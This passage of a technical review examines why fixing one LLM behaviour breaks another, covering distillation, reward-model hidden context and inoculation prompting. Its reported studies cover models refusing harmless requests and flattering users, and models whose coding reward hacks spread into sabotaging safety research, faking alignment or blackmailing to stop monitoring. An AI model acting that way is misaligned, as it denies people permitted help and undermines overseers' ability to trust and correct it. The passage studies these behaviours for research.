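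Zhang and colleagues then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. Three models from different companies acted as judges, and an answer failed if most of them found it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five OpenAI models failed on 9.7% of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. When five very different answers to a request all fail, there may be no answer that complies with the specification.

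When all five models fail a request, that does not prove a strict conflict, because they could have missed an acceptable answer. The researchers did not try to write one for each case. When the majority of judges decided whether an answer passed, at least one of the five answers passed on about 90% of the requests that divided the models most. By that standard, strict contradictions seem uncommon even among requests designed to provoke them. When a single judge's objection was enough to fail an answer, all five models failed on 49.4% of the most divisive requests.

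The gap between 9.7% and 49.4% shows how much the result depends on the grader. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time. The judges' Fleiss's kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Many of their disputes were about what a rule meant. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro approved an answer that pushed back on a request, because the specification allows a model to act like a conscientious employee. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected the answer because the user had only asked for changes to a text.

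In a summary of the study, Zhang and colleagues give the rule to assume best intentions as an example of a direct contradiction, because it often clashes with safety restrictions. When a request for risky information might come from a genuine researcher, refusing breaks the rule to assume best intentions, but helping may break a safety restriction. The conflict arises partly because the model does not know who is asking. Giving safety priority above a certain level of danger would remove the contradiction from the written rules, but the model would still refuse some genuine researchers. Zhang and colleagues think more careful drafting could resolve many of the contradictions and ambiguities they found.

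A stronger test would compare how well models follow two rules separately and together. It could start with *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026), which divides Anthropic's published rules into 205 separately testable statements and OpenAI's into 197. If models reliably followed each of two statements when tested alone, but neither models nor human experts could write an answer that satisfied both, a strict conflict would be the most likely explanation.

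### One student and several teachers

Developers can try to avoid conflicts by training a separate specialist for each subject and then combining their skills in one model. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the combined model, called the student, writes its own answer to each prompt. A teacher chosen by subject then assesses every word fragment. For fragment $y_t$, which follows the text $h_t$, the training signal is

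$$\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid h_t)-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid h_t).$$

If the teacher gives the fragment a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.2, the signal is +0.69, and training makes the fragment more likely. If the teacher instead gives it 0.1, the signal is −0.69, and training makes it less likely.

In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (August 2026), Li, Kong and colleagues found that the mixture of prompts determined which abilities improved and which declined, an effect they call a seesaw. This happened even though each prompt had only one teacher, so no answer had to satisfy two. They used two 1.5-billion-parameter teachers. JustRL, which was better at mathematics, taught that subject, and Nemotron taught science and following instructions, where it was better.

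As the researchers gave JustRL a larger share of a fixed number of prompts, the student's scores in science, coding and following instructions fell towards JustRL's own. They then reversed the teachers' roles and used a different student. With Nemotron teaching mathematics, giving it a larger share raised the same three scores. Science improved even though Nemotron, the better science teacher, was given only mathematics problems.

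The mathematics results were similar but weaker. With the roles reversed, JustRL taught only science and instruction following. Increasing the ratio of JustRL's prompts to Nemotron's from 8:25 to 25:8 raised the student's average on two hard mathematics tests from 21.7% to 22.7%. A one-point difference may be noise, so the movement of several scores in the same direction is better evidence.

#### Why routing did not confine the teachers

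Students learn more from a teacher than the subject being taught. Li and colleagues found that mathematics problems the teacher never solved were as useful for training as those it always solved, which suggests that students learn a way of reasoning rather than particular answers. Students trained by a single teacher on mathematics problems alone also got better at coding. Science scores fell when the teacher was JustRL, which is weaker at science than the student, whether the training prompts were about mathematics or science.

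The effect was strongest when teacher and student came from the same original model. Their next-token predictions were already similar and became more so during training, so the student became more like the teacher in all subjects. Teachers from a different original model mainly affected the subject they taught.

This difference can reverse the expected result. In another experiment, the mathematics teacher came from a different original model than the student, while the science teacher came from the same one as the student and was also very good at mathematics. Giving the mathematics teacher more prompts lowered the student's mathematics scores because it left fewer for the science teacher.

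These findings count against the explanation that whack-a-mole effects come from underspecified context. Mathematics problems are usually recognisable, and each subject always had the same teacher, so the training data indicated which teacher to imitate. The teachers' influence spread anyway. Clear context may therefore not be enough to prevent these effects when the same parameters serve several subjects. However, the researchers did not test whether naming the teacher in the prompt would help. Limited capacity could also have contributed, since most of the students had only 1.5 billion parameters.

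#### How much of the seesaw is real conflict?

In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) measured how much teacher models disagree. They trained three teachers from one model with 3 billion parameters, specializing in mathematics, coding and following instructions, then had all three assess the same student answers. One teacher assigned more than 2.7 times the probability that another did on only 0.62% of word fragments. Removing the most disputed fragments from training lowered the student's average score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, so those fragments were not limiting its performance.

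Answer length mattered far more. Instruction-following prompts made up 20.3% of all prompts, but their answers averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 for mathematics and coding. Since every token counted equally, instruction following made up only 0.99% of the training signal. Gao and colleagues gave each subject an equal share, then shifted weight towards subjects in which the student was still far from its teacher. They also updated the signal more often as the student changed.

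| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Following instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 18.0 | 17.6 | 41.5 | 25.7 |
| One student, standard method | 21.3 | 19.3 | 43.6 | 28.1 |
| One student, rebalanced | 22.4 | 21.7 | 49.6 | 31.2 |
| Three students, one per subject | 23.2 | 21.7 | 49.8 | 31.6 |

Combining the subjects in one student lowered performance by 3.5 points with the standard method but by only 0.3 after rebalancing. Rebalancing raised all three scores without a larger model, so the standard method had stopped well inside the Pareto front. A measure based on single fragments could still miss small disagreements that add up over thousands of fragments, and Gao and colleagues tested the full method on only one student model. *Nash-MOPD* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support from a different student. Its method sent more prompts to subjects that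 were improving slowly and beat fixed shares of prompts on eight of nine measures.

Some subjects seem harder to combine than others. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that student models could learn mathematics and coding together with little loss. When medicine was paired with either subject, the gradients conflicted in many of the model's layers, and medical scores were lower than when the student learned medicine alone. Tian and colleagues then used the other subject's teacher as a critic. Training gave more weight to fragments where both teachers' corrections agreed, and removed part of any update that would have moved the student away from the critic's preferences. This raised medical accuracy by 5.6 to 8.8 points over the standard method, which suggests that much of the loss was avoidable interference.

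### Conflicts that would remain

If the apprentice and the burglar type the same words and the model has no other information about them, their suspicion scores are the same, $d$ is zero, and better discrimination cannot separate them. A more capable model might detect subtler clues if there are any, but otherwise it needs more context. It could ask about the user's purpose, though a burglar can lie. It could also give general information that is useful to an apprentice but of little help in a burglary.

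Better graders cannot remove a disagreement about what matters. One request in the specification study was about whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for lower prices on equity grounds, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability. A balanced answer might satisfy two moderate graders. But if each grader accepts only a clear recommendation for its own side, the conflict is strict because no answer can satisfy both, and measuring their preferences more accurately would make that more obvious.

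Limits on an answer's form can also create strict conflicts. If the warnings that Korean industry rules require for investment advice take up 150 characters, a 100-character answer can't include them all. Developers can resolve the conflict by allowing longer answers about investments, which changes one of the goals rather than the model.

Two judges may prefer different answers to the same prompt because they have different users in mind, rather than different values. If the preference data do not record which user each judge had in mind, the result looks like a strict conflict, even though one more sentence in the prompt could resolve it.

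## Does the training data fail to say when each behaviour is wanted?

Suppose half of an assistant's users are programmers asking about bugs in their code, and half are patients asking about their test results. The table gives invented ratings, from 0 to 1, for two styles of answer.

| Style | Programmers | Patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always blunt | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Always gentle | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
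| Blunt with programmers, gentle with patients | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

If the developer switches the assistant from blunt to gentle, patients' ratings rise by 0.5 and programmers' fall by 0.4. Using either style for everyone involves this trade-off, but an assistant that chose its style by context would get the better score in both groups.

The context doesn't have to be perfectly clear. If the assistant identifies the user's group correctly with probability $p$, its average rating is

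$$0.85p+0.40(1-p),$$

because a wrong guess gives programmers a gentle answer and patients a blunt one, which average 0.40. This beats the best single style once $p$ exceeds about 56%. But the training data must also show that the style should depend on the group, and often it does not.

### What a reward model learns from mixed raters

Even before training starts, preference data can lack the context that determines which behaviour is wanted. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. In the example, the hidden context is whether the rater is a programmer or a patient. A reward model that receives only the conversation has to give each answer the same score for everyone.

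They proved how standard training arrives at that score. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of all raters who prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, whatever their circumstances. The Borda count of $a$ is its average share against the alternatives in the set $\mathcal{A}$:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b).$$

With unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda counts. The Borda count is a voting rule, and like most voting rules it reflects how many people prefer an answer but not how strongly they prefer it.

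With equal numbers of programmers and patients, the reward model would therefore score blunt and gentle answers the same, although gentle answers have the higher average. With 52 programmers and 48 patients, it would score blunt answers higher, although they would average 0.61 and gentle ones 0.64. If the next group of raters had 48 programmers and 52 patients, the reward model would score gentle answers higher, and further training could reverse the gains and losses on the two evaluations.

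Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to favour answers that omit it. This slightly improves the service for most users but seriously harms the students who need the grant.

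If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the ranking still matches the average benefit to users. But the researchers also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has.

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, replaces the single score with a range of possible scores. One version gives each answer $a$ a mean $\hat\mu(a)$ and a variance $\hat\sigma^2(a)$, and learns a large variance where raters' choices are inconsistent. The share of variation that the answers themselves explain is then

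$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(a)]+\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2(a)]}.$$

They tested it on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The method had therefore detected that information was missing, without any record of which criterion each rater had used.

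The missing information also affected safety. The researchers gave reward models a safe and a harmful answer to each trick prompt and counted how often each model preferred the harmful one. The last column shows how often each model agreed with raters about which answer to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
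| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, mean score | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score comes from the bottom 1% of the range, so it penalises answers that some raters might strongly dislike. Compared with the standard model, it roughly halved the preference for harmful answers but lowered helpfulness by two points. The mean score did worse than the standard model, so all of the improvement came from caution. The researchers did not train a chatbot with any of these reward models.

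Cautious scoring does not restore the missing context either. In the blunt and gentle example, it would favour gentle answers for everyone, because their lowest rating is 0.5, compared with 0.3 for blunt answers. Programmers would still be unhappy. To reach 0.85, the developer would have to record who each rater was and make sure the assistant could get the same information about its users.

### Searching for misplaced behaviours

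A model can also apply the wrong behaviour when the prompt is clear. Murray and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 5+8=13, called the sum incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Small changes in wording had a large effect. The model rejected "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 trials but never rejected "Isn't 2+5=7?"

To find such errors systematically, they built a search program called SURF. It starts with a description of a misplaced behaviour, such as refusing a harmless request, and a long list of prompt features taken from Tülu 3's training data. Each round has four steps:

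1. A language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five features, such as formal vocabulary or a limit on the length of the answer.
2. The model under test answers the prompts, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the misplaced behaviour.
3. The program keeps the highest-scoring prompts so far and weights each feature by the total score of the kept prompts that contain it.
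4. The next round draws features in proportion to these weights.

The search usually stabilised after 5 to 15 rounds. Murray and colleagues ran it on seven models, most of them leading commercial models of late 2025, and examined 75 prompts from each search. The share of prompts that led a model to wrongly contradict the user ranged from 9% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 85% for Tülu 3, with Haiku 4.5 at 52%. For needless refusals, the share was 1% for Opus 4.5 but 100% for four other models. Needless mathematics was much rarer.

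These percentages measure how well the search worked, not how often ordinary users would encounter the errors. But the errors depended little on the prompts' exact wording. When the researchers rewrote the best prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version, the failure rates fell only slightly, and most remained in the tens of percent.

### Tracing the errors to the data

A second program, TURF, looks for the training examples behind an error. It needs the training data, so Murray and colleagues used it on Tülu 3, whose data are public. A language model first describes each training prompt and each training answer in ten short phrases, and the program sorts the prompt phrases into 25,000 groups of similar meaning. When an answer is faulty, one judge model describes it without being told the fault, and a second judge model picks out the phrases responsible for the fault. The program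 then finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers and counts which kinds of prompt led to them. The feature of the user's prompt with the highest count is the likely trigger.

For example, formal vocabulary triggered Tülu 3 to write code that nobody had asked for, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from a single coding dataset. The developers wanted to teach the model to code, but it also learned to treat elaborate English as a sign of a coding task.

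#### The LaTeX test

Some of these associations lower benchmark scores. NuminaMath, a mathematics dataset, makes up 6.8% of Tülu 3's supervised data. About 23% of its prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets, and 65% of its answers use sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so it has to make up the output of any sympy code it writes.

Murray and colleagues took questions from another mathematics set and added LaTeX formatting without changing their meaning. The model's use of sympy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the outputs it invented were often wrong. Reinforcement learning on mathematics had not removed the habit. Adding NuminaMath may well have improved the model's mathematics overall, but it also made its accuracy depend on how a question is formatted.

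#### Reformatted logic questions

Tülu 3's training data also include tasks in which the model extracts information from a passage. These tasks use stock headings such as "Context:", and the expected answer is usually one word. The researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks, in this style, but did not ask for short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no working, and its accuracy fell by 14%. A Qwen2 model with different training data showed little change in length or accuracy, so the new format had not simply made the questions harder. Tülu 3 still reasoned through the same questions in their original form, so it had not lost the ability to reason.

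#### Rejecting true facts

These two tests show that a feature of the prompt changes the behaviour, but not that a particular dataset taught the model to respond that way. Murray and colleagues tested the effect of the training data on the false-invention prompts by varying the number of examples that reject a false claim, such as James Watt inventing the airplane, and the number that accept a true one. Models wrongly rejected fewer true facts when the rejections were removed or acceptances were added. Leaving out the rest of CoCoNot, which teaches the model to push back in other situations, reduced these errors further.

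The models still rejected more than 90% of false claims in every case, so the researchers had corrected one behaviour without giving up the other or using a larger model. This is good evidence for the underspecified context explanation, though the experiments covered only a narrow behaviour and only supervised fine-tuning.

Model size made little difference. Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same supervised data. Murray and colleagues measured three associations, and models of all three sizes had clearly learned them, though the smallest followed them most consistently. This is what one would expect if the cause is underspecified context.

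Tülu 3 also wrongly rejected fewer true facts when the researchers put earlier exchanges in front of a question about an invention, even if all those exchanges were themselves rejections. The researchers suspect that the extra text simply made the prompt less like the training examples. An improvement after adding context therefore doesn't prove that the model needed the information in it.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

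Developers can also supply context during training by changing the prompts and keeping the answers. In inoculation prompting, when a dataset teaches a useful skill but its answers also contain a bad habit, they add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the habit. The model can then learn the habit as a response to a request rather than as its normal behaviour. The developers remove the instruction when the model is deployed.

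Two groups introduced the method in October 2025 in papers with the same main title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to mathematics questions, all written in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model then used both Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversation. When every training prompt included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

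The group then added an instruction to be a malicious assistant to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour learned on a narrow task spreads to unrelated ones. The instruction greatly reduced the spread for all three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task. This also helps to explain why saying the task was for a security course had prevented emergent misalignment in GPT-4o.

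Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the training answers less surprising to the model. When the model gives the next word fragment of a training answer a probability $p$, training raises that fragment's score by an amount proportional to $1-p$. This factor is 0.95 when $p$ is 0.05, but only 0.1 if an instruction to speak Spanish has already raised $p$ to 0.9. Training then puts little pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

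If this account is right, the meaning of the instruction should matter, and it did. A similar sentence that did not mention the flaw in the code failed to prevent misalignment. In another test, the researchers first taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then also helped prevent Spanish responses. The same method worked less well with a character called Alice who writes in capital letters.

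In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on cheating in code, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, flattery in mathematics and abusive replies on Reddit. In the coding test, every training answer was written to pass the visible test but fail on other inputs. With two of the four instructions, the model wrote more correct solutions after this training than before it. Instructions that strongly brought out a bad habit before training tended to work better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, the untrained base model did not follow any of the instructions, so the correlation could not be measured.

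The exact wording can matter too much. In the flattery test, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one instruction much less effective. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) also cites research by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the benefit to having any fixed text in the training prompts. If the model learns to expect that text, removing it weakens everything the model learned, including the useful skill.

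#### Reward hacking

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but the most important application is reinforcement learning, where models find their own ways to cheat. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research and pretend to be aligned. Instructions that presented the cheating as acceptable during training most reliably prevented this spread to other behaviour. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has since used this method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

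In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They made the tests for 103 programming problems wrong, so that an honest solution would fail, and told the model about ways to cheat. By the end of training, it cheated almost every time. They then measured misalignment in other situations, for example whether the model would frame a colleague or use blackmail to stop a monitoring system.

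Models trained with inoculation, meaning that their training prompts described cheating as acceptable, learned to cheat just as thoroughly as models trained without it. But elsewhere they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Five runs without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a scale where higher is worse.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model the same message before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model then praised reward hacking and defended it in debate. But after learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every run without the documents. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and bad character. A general statement learned earlier did not have the same effect as a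 sentence in the prompt where the cheating occurred.

Other results are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the training instruction and almost never without it. But Jose and Stastny report that a replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation, and Africa and Holmes cite a study by Wong and colleagues that found only partial protection. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training answers, so an instruction that permits cheating can also lead it to discover the cheats sooner.

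#### Where the boundary leaks

Inoculated models can still show the unwanted behaviour in response to prompts that weren't meant to request it. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could make a model misaligned even after inoculation against insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) confirmed on three datasets that harmless instructions could trigger misalignment if they resembled the training instruction in form, even if they meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers, or on answers with written reasoning, made this less common but did not stop it.

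The same group showed that ordinary mixtures of data can create such hidden conditions without any inoculation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but gave them 4.3% of the time when asked how to do so in the maritime industry. They also trained GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% insecure code. It then gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of questions that asked for the answer in a code template, but to fewer than 0.4% of the same questions without the template, so a developer who tested only the plain questions would have concluded that the mixture was safe.

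Which prompts act as triggers depends on more than their wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts by the internal activity they produced in Qwen2.5 models just before the answer. The closer this activity was to that of the inoculated training examples, the more strongly the unwanted behaviour returned. Similarity of internal activity predicted this better than similarity of wording. Other prompts can also trigger unwanted behaviour when training uses a special marker instead of an English instruction. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), sentences that negated the marker or replaced it with English synonyms often still produced misaligned behaviour.

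#### Showing both sides of the boundary

If every training prompt asks for the bad habit, the model never sees how to behave when a prompt doesn't ask for it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) therefore left the request out of some prompts. They assumed developers could identify a small set of clean examples, 5% of the data, that showed the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. They repeated these examples to fill 25% of training and paired them with varied prompts that did not ask for the habit. The other examples kept the inoculating instruction, which did ask for it.

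Across six combinations of model and behaviour, this stratified version reduced leaks and preserved more of the wanted behaviour than plain inoculation. A control used the same examples, repeated equally often, but put the inoculating instruction in front of all of them, and it did worse on both measures. The answers were identical, so the difference came from the information in the prompts about when each behaviour was wanted. When the data was sorted wrongly, flawed answers under ordinary prompts increased leaks substantially, while clean answers under the inoculating instruction did little harm.

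Africa and Holmes tested the stratified method on newer models, using programming answers that cheat by hard-coding the expected result. The table shows how often each model hard-coded an answer.

| Model | Not asked, no inoculation | Not asked, stratified inoculation | Asked, before training | Asked, stratified inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3% | 4.9% | 31.5% | 75.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.5% | 5.3% | 96.9% | 80.1% |
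| OLMo-3.1-32B | 87.1% | 5.7% | 40.1% | 80.9% |

Some of the improvement may come from the clean examples rather than the instruction. But the last two columns show that Qwen and OLMo had learned to cheat more readily when asked, though they rarely cheated otherwise. A model can evidently learn both behaviours if the training data show when each is wanted.

The method worked less well against flattery. The share of wrong answers that Qwen confirmed as correct fell from 29.8% to 17.7%, but OLMo's share only went from 14.9% to 14.7%. In Africa and Holmes's own method, the inoculating instruction is an invented token that users cannot type. When Qwen models were trained on reckless sports advice, typing the English instruction had produced misaligned answers 32% of the time, and the new token cut this to 0.1%. However, the token failed against flattery and made OLMo lose part of the wanted behaviour.

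### When instructions make a model worse

If missing context were the whole problem, we might expect clear instructions to help without any training. Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026) tested this on sycophancy in *Beacon*. They gave 12 models 75 questions, each with two answers, one well reasoned and one that flattered the user or avoided disagreement, and asked the models to pick the better one. They then repeated the test after giving each model an instruction that targeted its most common kind of mistake.

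Accuracy fell in six models, rose in two and stayed the same in four. Three of the 12 had failed mainly because they did not reply with a single letter. Without those three, accuracy fell in six models, rose in one and stayed the same in two. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 88.0% to 78.7%, a net loss of seven questions, and Gemma 2 27B fell from 93.3% to 61.3%, a loss of 24. Two of the other falls were a single question each, so they may be noise.

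The result is a useful warning about prompts, but weak evidence against underspecified context as an explanation. The instructions told the models to penalise warmth or caution everywhere, without explaining when either is appropriate. Gemma was told to prefer a confident recommendation to a balanced or cautious answer, whereas the human raters had been told to reward nuanced reasoning. The instruction therefore changed the standard the model was supposed to apply, just as switching from blunt to gentle helps one group at the expense of the other. The models also judged finished answers rather than writing their own, and nobody trained them on the instructions.

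Llama's result is harder to explain away. It was instructed to ignore emotional comfort, yet by its own classification, answers based on emotional comfort made up 69% of its mistakes afterwards, up from 63%. Stating a rule in the prompt evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can follow it.

### What would refute the explanation

If a loss remains when the context is clear in both training and testing, underspecified context cannot have caused it. In the opening example, a developer could check this by training a model on both blunt and gentle answers, with a sentence in each training and test prompt that identifies the user as a programmer or a patient. The developer could also train two copies of the same starting model, one only on programmers' prompts and the other only on patients', to measure what it can achieve on each group. Because extra text can change behaviour by itself, a control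 model should be trained with sentences of the same length that reveal nothing about the user.

If the labelled model matched both specialists and the control did not, missing context would be the best explanation. If the labelled model fell as far short as the control, the cause would have to be something else, such as interference or limited capacity. The test prompts should describe the user in new words, since the leaks show that a model can learn the wording of a label instead of its meaning. The developer should also check that the model can tell from the prompt who is asking, since it may miss context that is clear to a person.

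The stratified experiments come close to this test. With an ordinary assistant prompt, the unwanted behaviour was about as rare as in models trained entirely on clean examples, so clear context removed nearly all of the loss. Over a wider range of prompts, the behaviour still sometimes appeared. That could mean that it was still unclear which behaviour was wanted for unfamiliar prompts, or that learning the unwanted behaviour had done damage that no label could prevent.

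The distillation seesaw is harder to explain this way, because training on mathematics changed science scores even though the subjects were easy to recognise. Researchers could repeat the experiment with the teacher's name in every prompt, during training and testing. If science scores still fell as the teacher weaker at science received more mathematics prompts, that would rule out underspecified context as the main cause.

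## What do the remedies reveal about the cause?

Trying a remedy for a whack-a-mole effect can also test explanations of its cause, because they differ on which remedies should work. In the table below, "old" means the ability that got worse and "new" means the behaviour that developers were training.

| Change | Limited capacity | Interference | Overconstrained goals | Underspecified context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
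| Larger model | Loss shrinks | Little change | No change | Little change |
| Joint training from the start | Loss remains | Loss shrinks | Loss remains | Loss remains if the examples are still ambiguous |
| Clearer prompt at test time | No change | May bring back a hidden ability | No change unless the prompt changes the goal | Old recovers if the model learned both behaviours |
| Brief retraining on the old ability | Old recovers, new gets worse | Hidden ability returns quickly, new mostly survives | Old recovers, new gets worse | Old recovers, new gets worse in unclear cases |
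| Context labels in training and testing | No change | Little change | No change | Both recover |
| New mixture weights | One rises, the other falls | Both may improve | One rises, the other falls | One rises, the other falls |

These predictions apply to cases with a single cause. Developers also need to measure both scores after brief retraining, because the old ability can recover under any of the four explanations, but only interference predicts that the new behaviour will mostly survive.

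Real remedies are harder to interpret because they often change several things at once. Many of them also weaken the training, which would reduce the performance loss on other evaluations whatever its cause. A good test therefore compares the remedy with simply training less.

### Averaging old and new weights

One remedy needs no extra data. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, studied OpenLLaMA-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning it on conversations, they had it write 32 answers to each prompt, trained it on the answer that a reward model scored highest, and repeated the process. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

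They then averaged each weight in the final model, $\theta$, with its value before this training, $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta.$$

At $\alpha=0.2$, the averaged model keeps a fifth of the change in each weight. At a given reward, averaging preserved more of the old abilities than almost any other method tested, including early stopping, low-rank updates and penalties for changing the weights.

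The most informative comparison is with early stopping, which averaging outperformed. If averaging had only undone some of the training, it should have worked no better than stopping sooner. Its advantage suggests that the full update included damage that was not necessary for the reward, as the interference explanation predicts. Averaging neither enlarged the model nor clarified the context, so the other explanations give less reason to expect this result.

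Lin and colleagues also tried mixing in pretraining text, the remedy that had worked well for InstructGPT. Even with four times as much pretraining text as alignment data, mixing beat averaging only on reading comprehension. The added text was about 0.1% of the original pretraining data, so it may have left out much of what was needed to maintain the model's skills.

#### Why layers differ

The effect of averaging depended on which layers were averaged. The researchers divided the model's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers improved both the reward and the old abilities, while the other groups gave different trade-offs.

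They suggest that early layers represent basic features, such as the meanings of words, which are useful for both kinds of task. If the old and new models rely on different features, their average can use both sets, which are less likely to fail together. They analysed this in a simplified classifier where each model uses $n$ features, the two have $n_o$ of these in common, and each feature fails with probability $p$. Averaging then helps similar tasks more than unrelated ones by

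$$F\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}\right)-F\!\left((1-p)\sqrt{n}\right),$$

where $F$ is an increasing function. If both models use exactly the same features, the two terms are equal and the advantage disappears. If they have none in common, the number inside the first $F$ is $\sqrt{2}$ times the number inside the second. A language model is much more complicated than this classifier, so the result makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it.

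Lin and colleagues then chose a separate $\alpha$ for each group of layers. On Zephyr-7B-β, a model already trained with DPO, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%, reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and translation from 36.6 to 37.2. These gains are small, and they acknowledge that some alignment tax remained. Averaging does not always avoid a trade-off, since in the later CapTrack study it gave up some of the gain in legal performance.

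### Staying close to the old model's answers

Developers can also penalise a model when its answers depart from those of the original model. Unlike the usual drift penalty, a penalty on a separate set of prompts, $A$, can protect behaviour outside the new task:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right].$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the one in training.

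In 2025, researchers tested this penalty and six other methods on Qwen3-8B. They wanted to see whether a model can learn something narrow without changing elsewhere, so they trained it on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the bad behaviour to medicine. They had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers available. Mixing these into the training data did not stop the bad behaviour from spreading, and giving them enough weight to stop it made the model learn the medical task less well. The penalty balanced the two goals better but did not remove the trade-off.

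This result suggests that preserving the model's existing behaviour can work better than reteaching good behaviour from a few examples. However, the example answers did not come from Qwen3, and some were not very well aligned. Mixing might have worked better with answers written by the original model.

The same group found a loss that looks more like underspecified context. They trained a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, a user proposed an answer, always a correct one, and asked for confirmation. The training improved the model's mathematics but made it more likely to agree with wrong answers, even about medicine and capital cities. The examples were equally compatible with confirming only correct answers and confirming every answer.

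To prevent this, the researchers added examples that corrected users' mistakes. The model stopped agreeing with wrong answers about greatest common divisors only when the corrections covered that subject, not when they covered capital cities. The corrections seem to have worked only when they were close to the cases where the model had learned the wrong rule, though results varied considerably between runs.

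*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem in a commercial chatbot. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, ChatGLM called itself "an AI assistant" instead of ChatGLM when users asked who it was. It also became worse at producing valid JSON, a format that other software can read. The developers attribute these losses to differences between the data used for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, or to a reward model that missed such details. Their remedy was to keep training on a small set of human-written answers for particular tasks. This can protect the behaviours that developers think to include, but it offers less protection for others.

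### Changing the training examples

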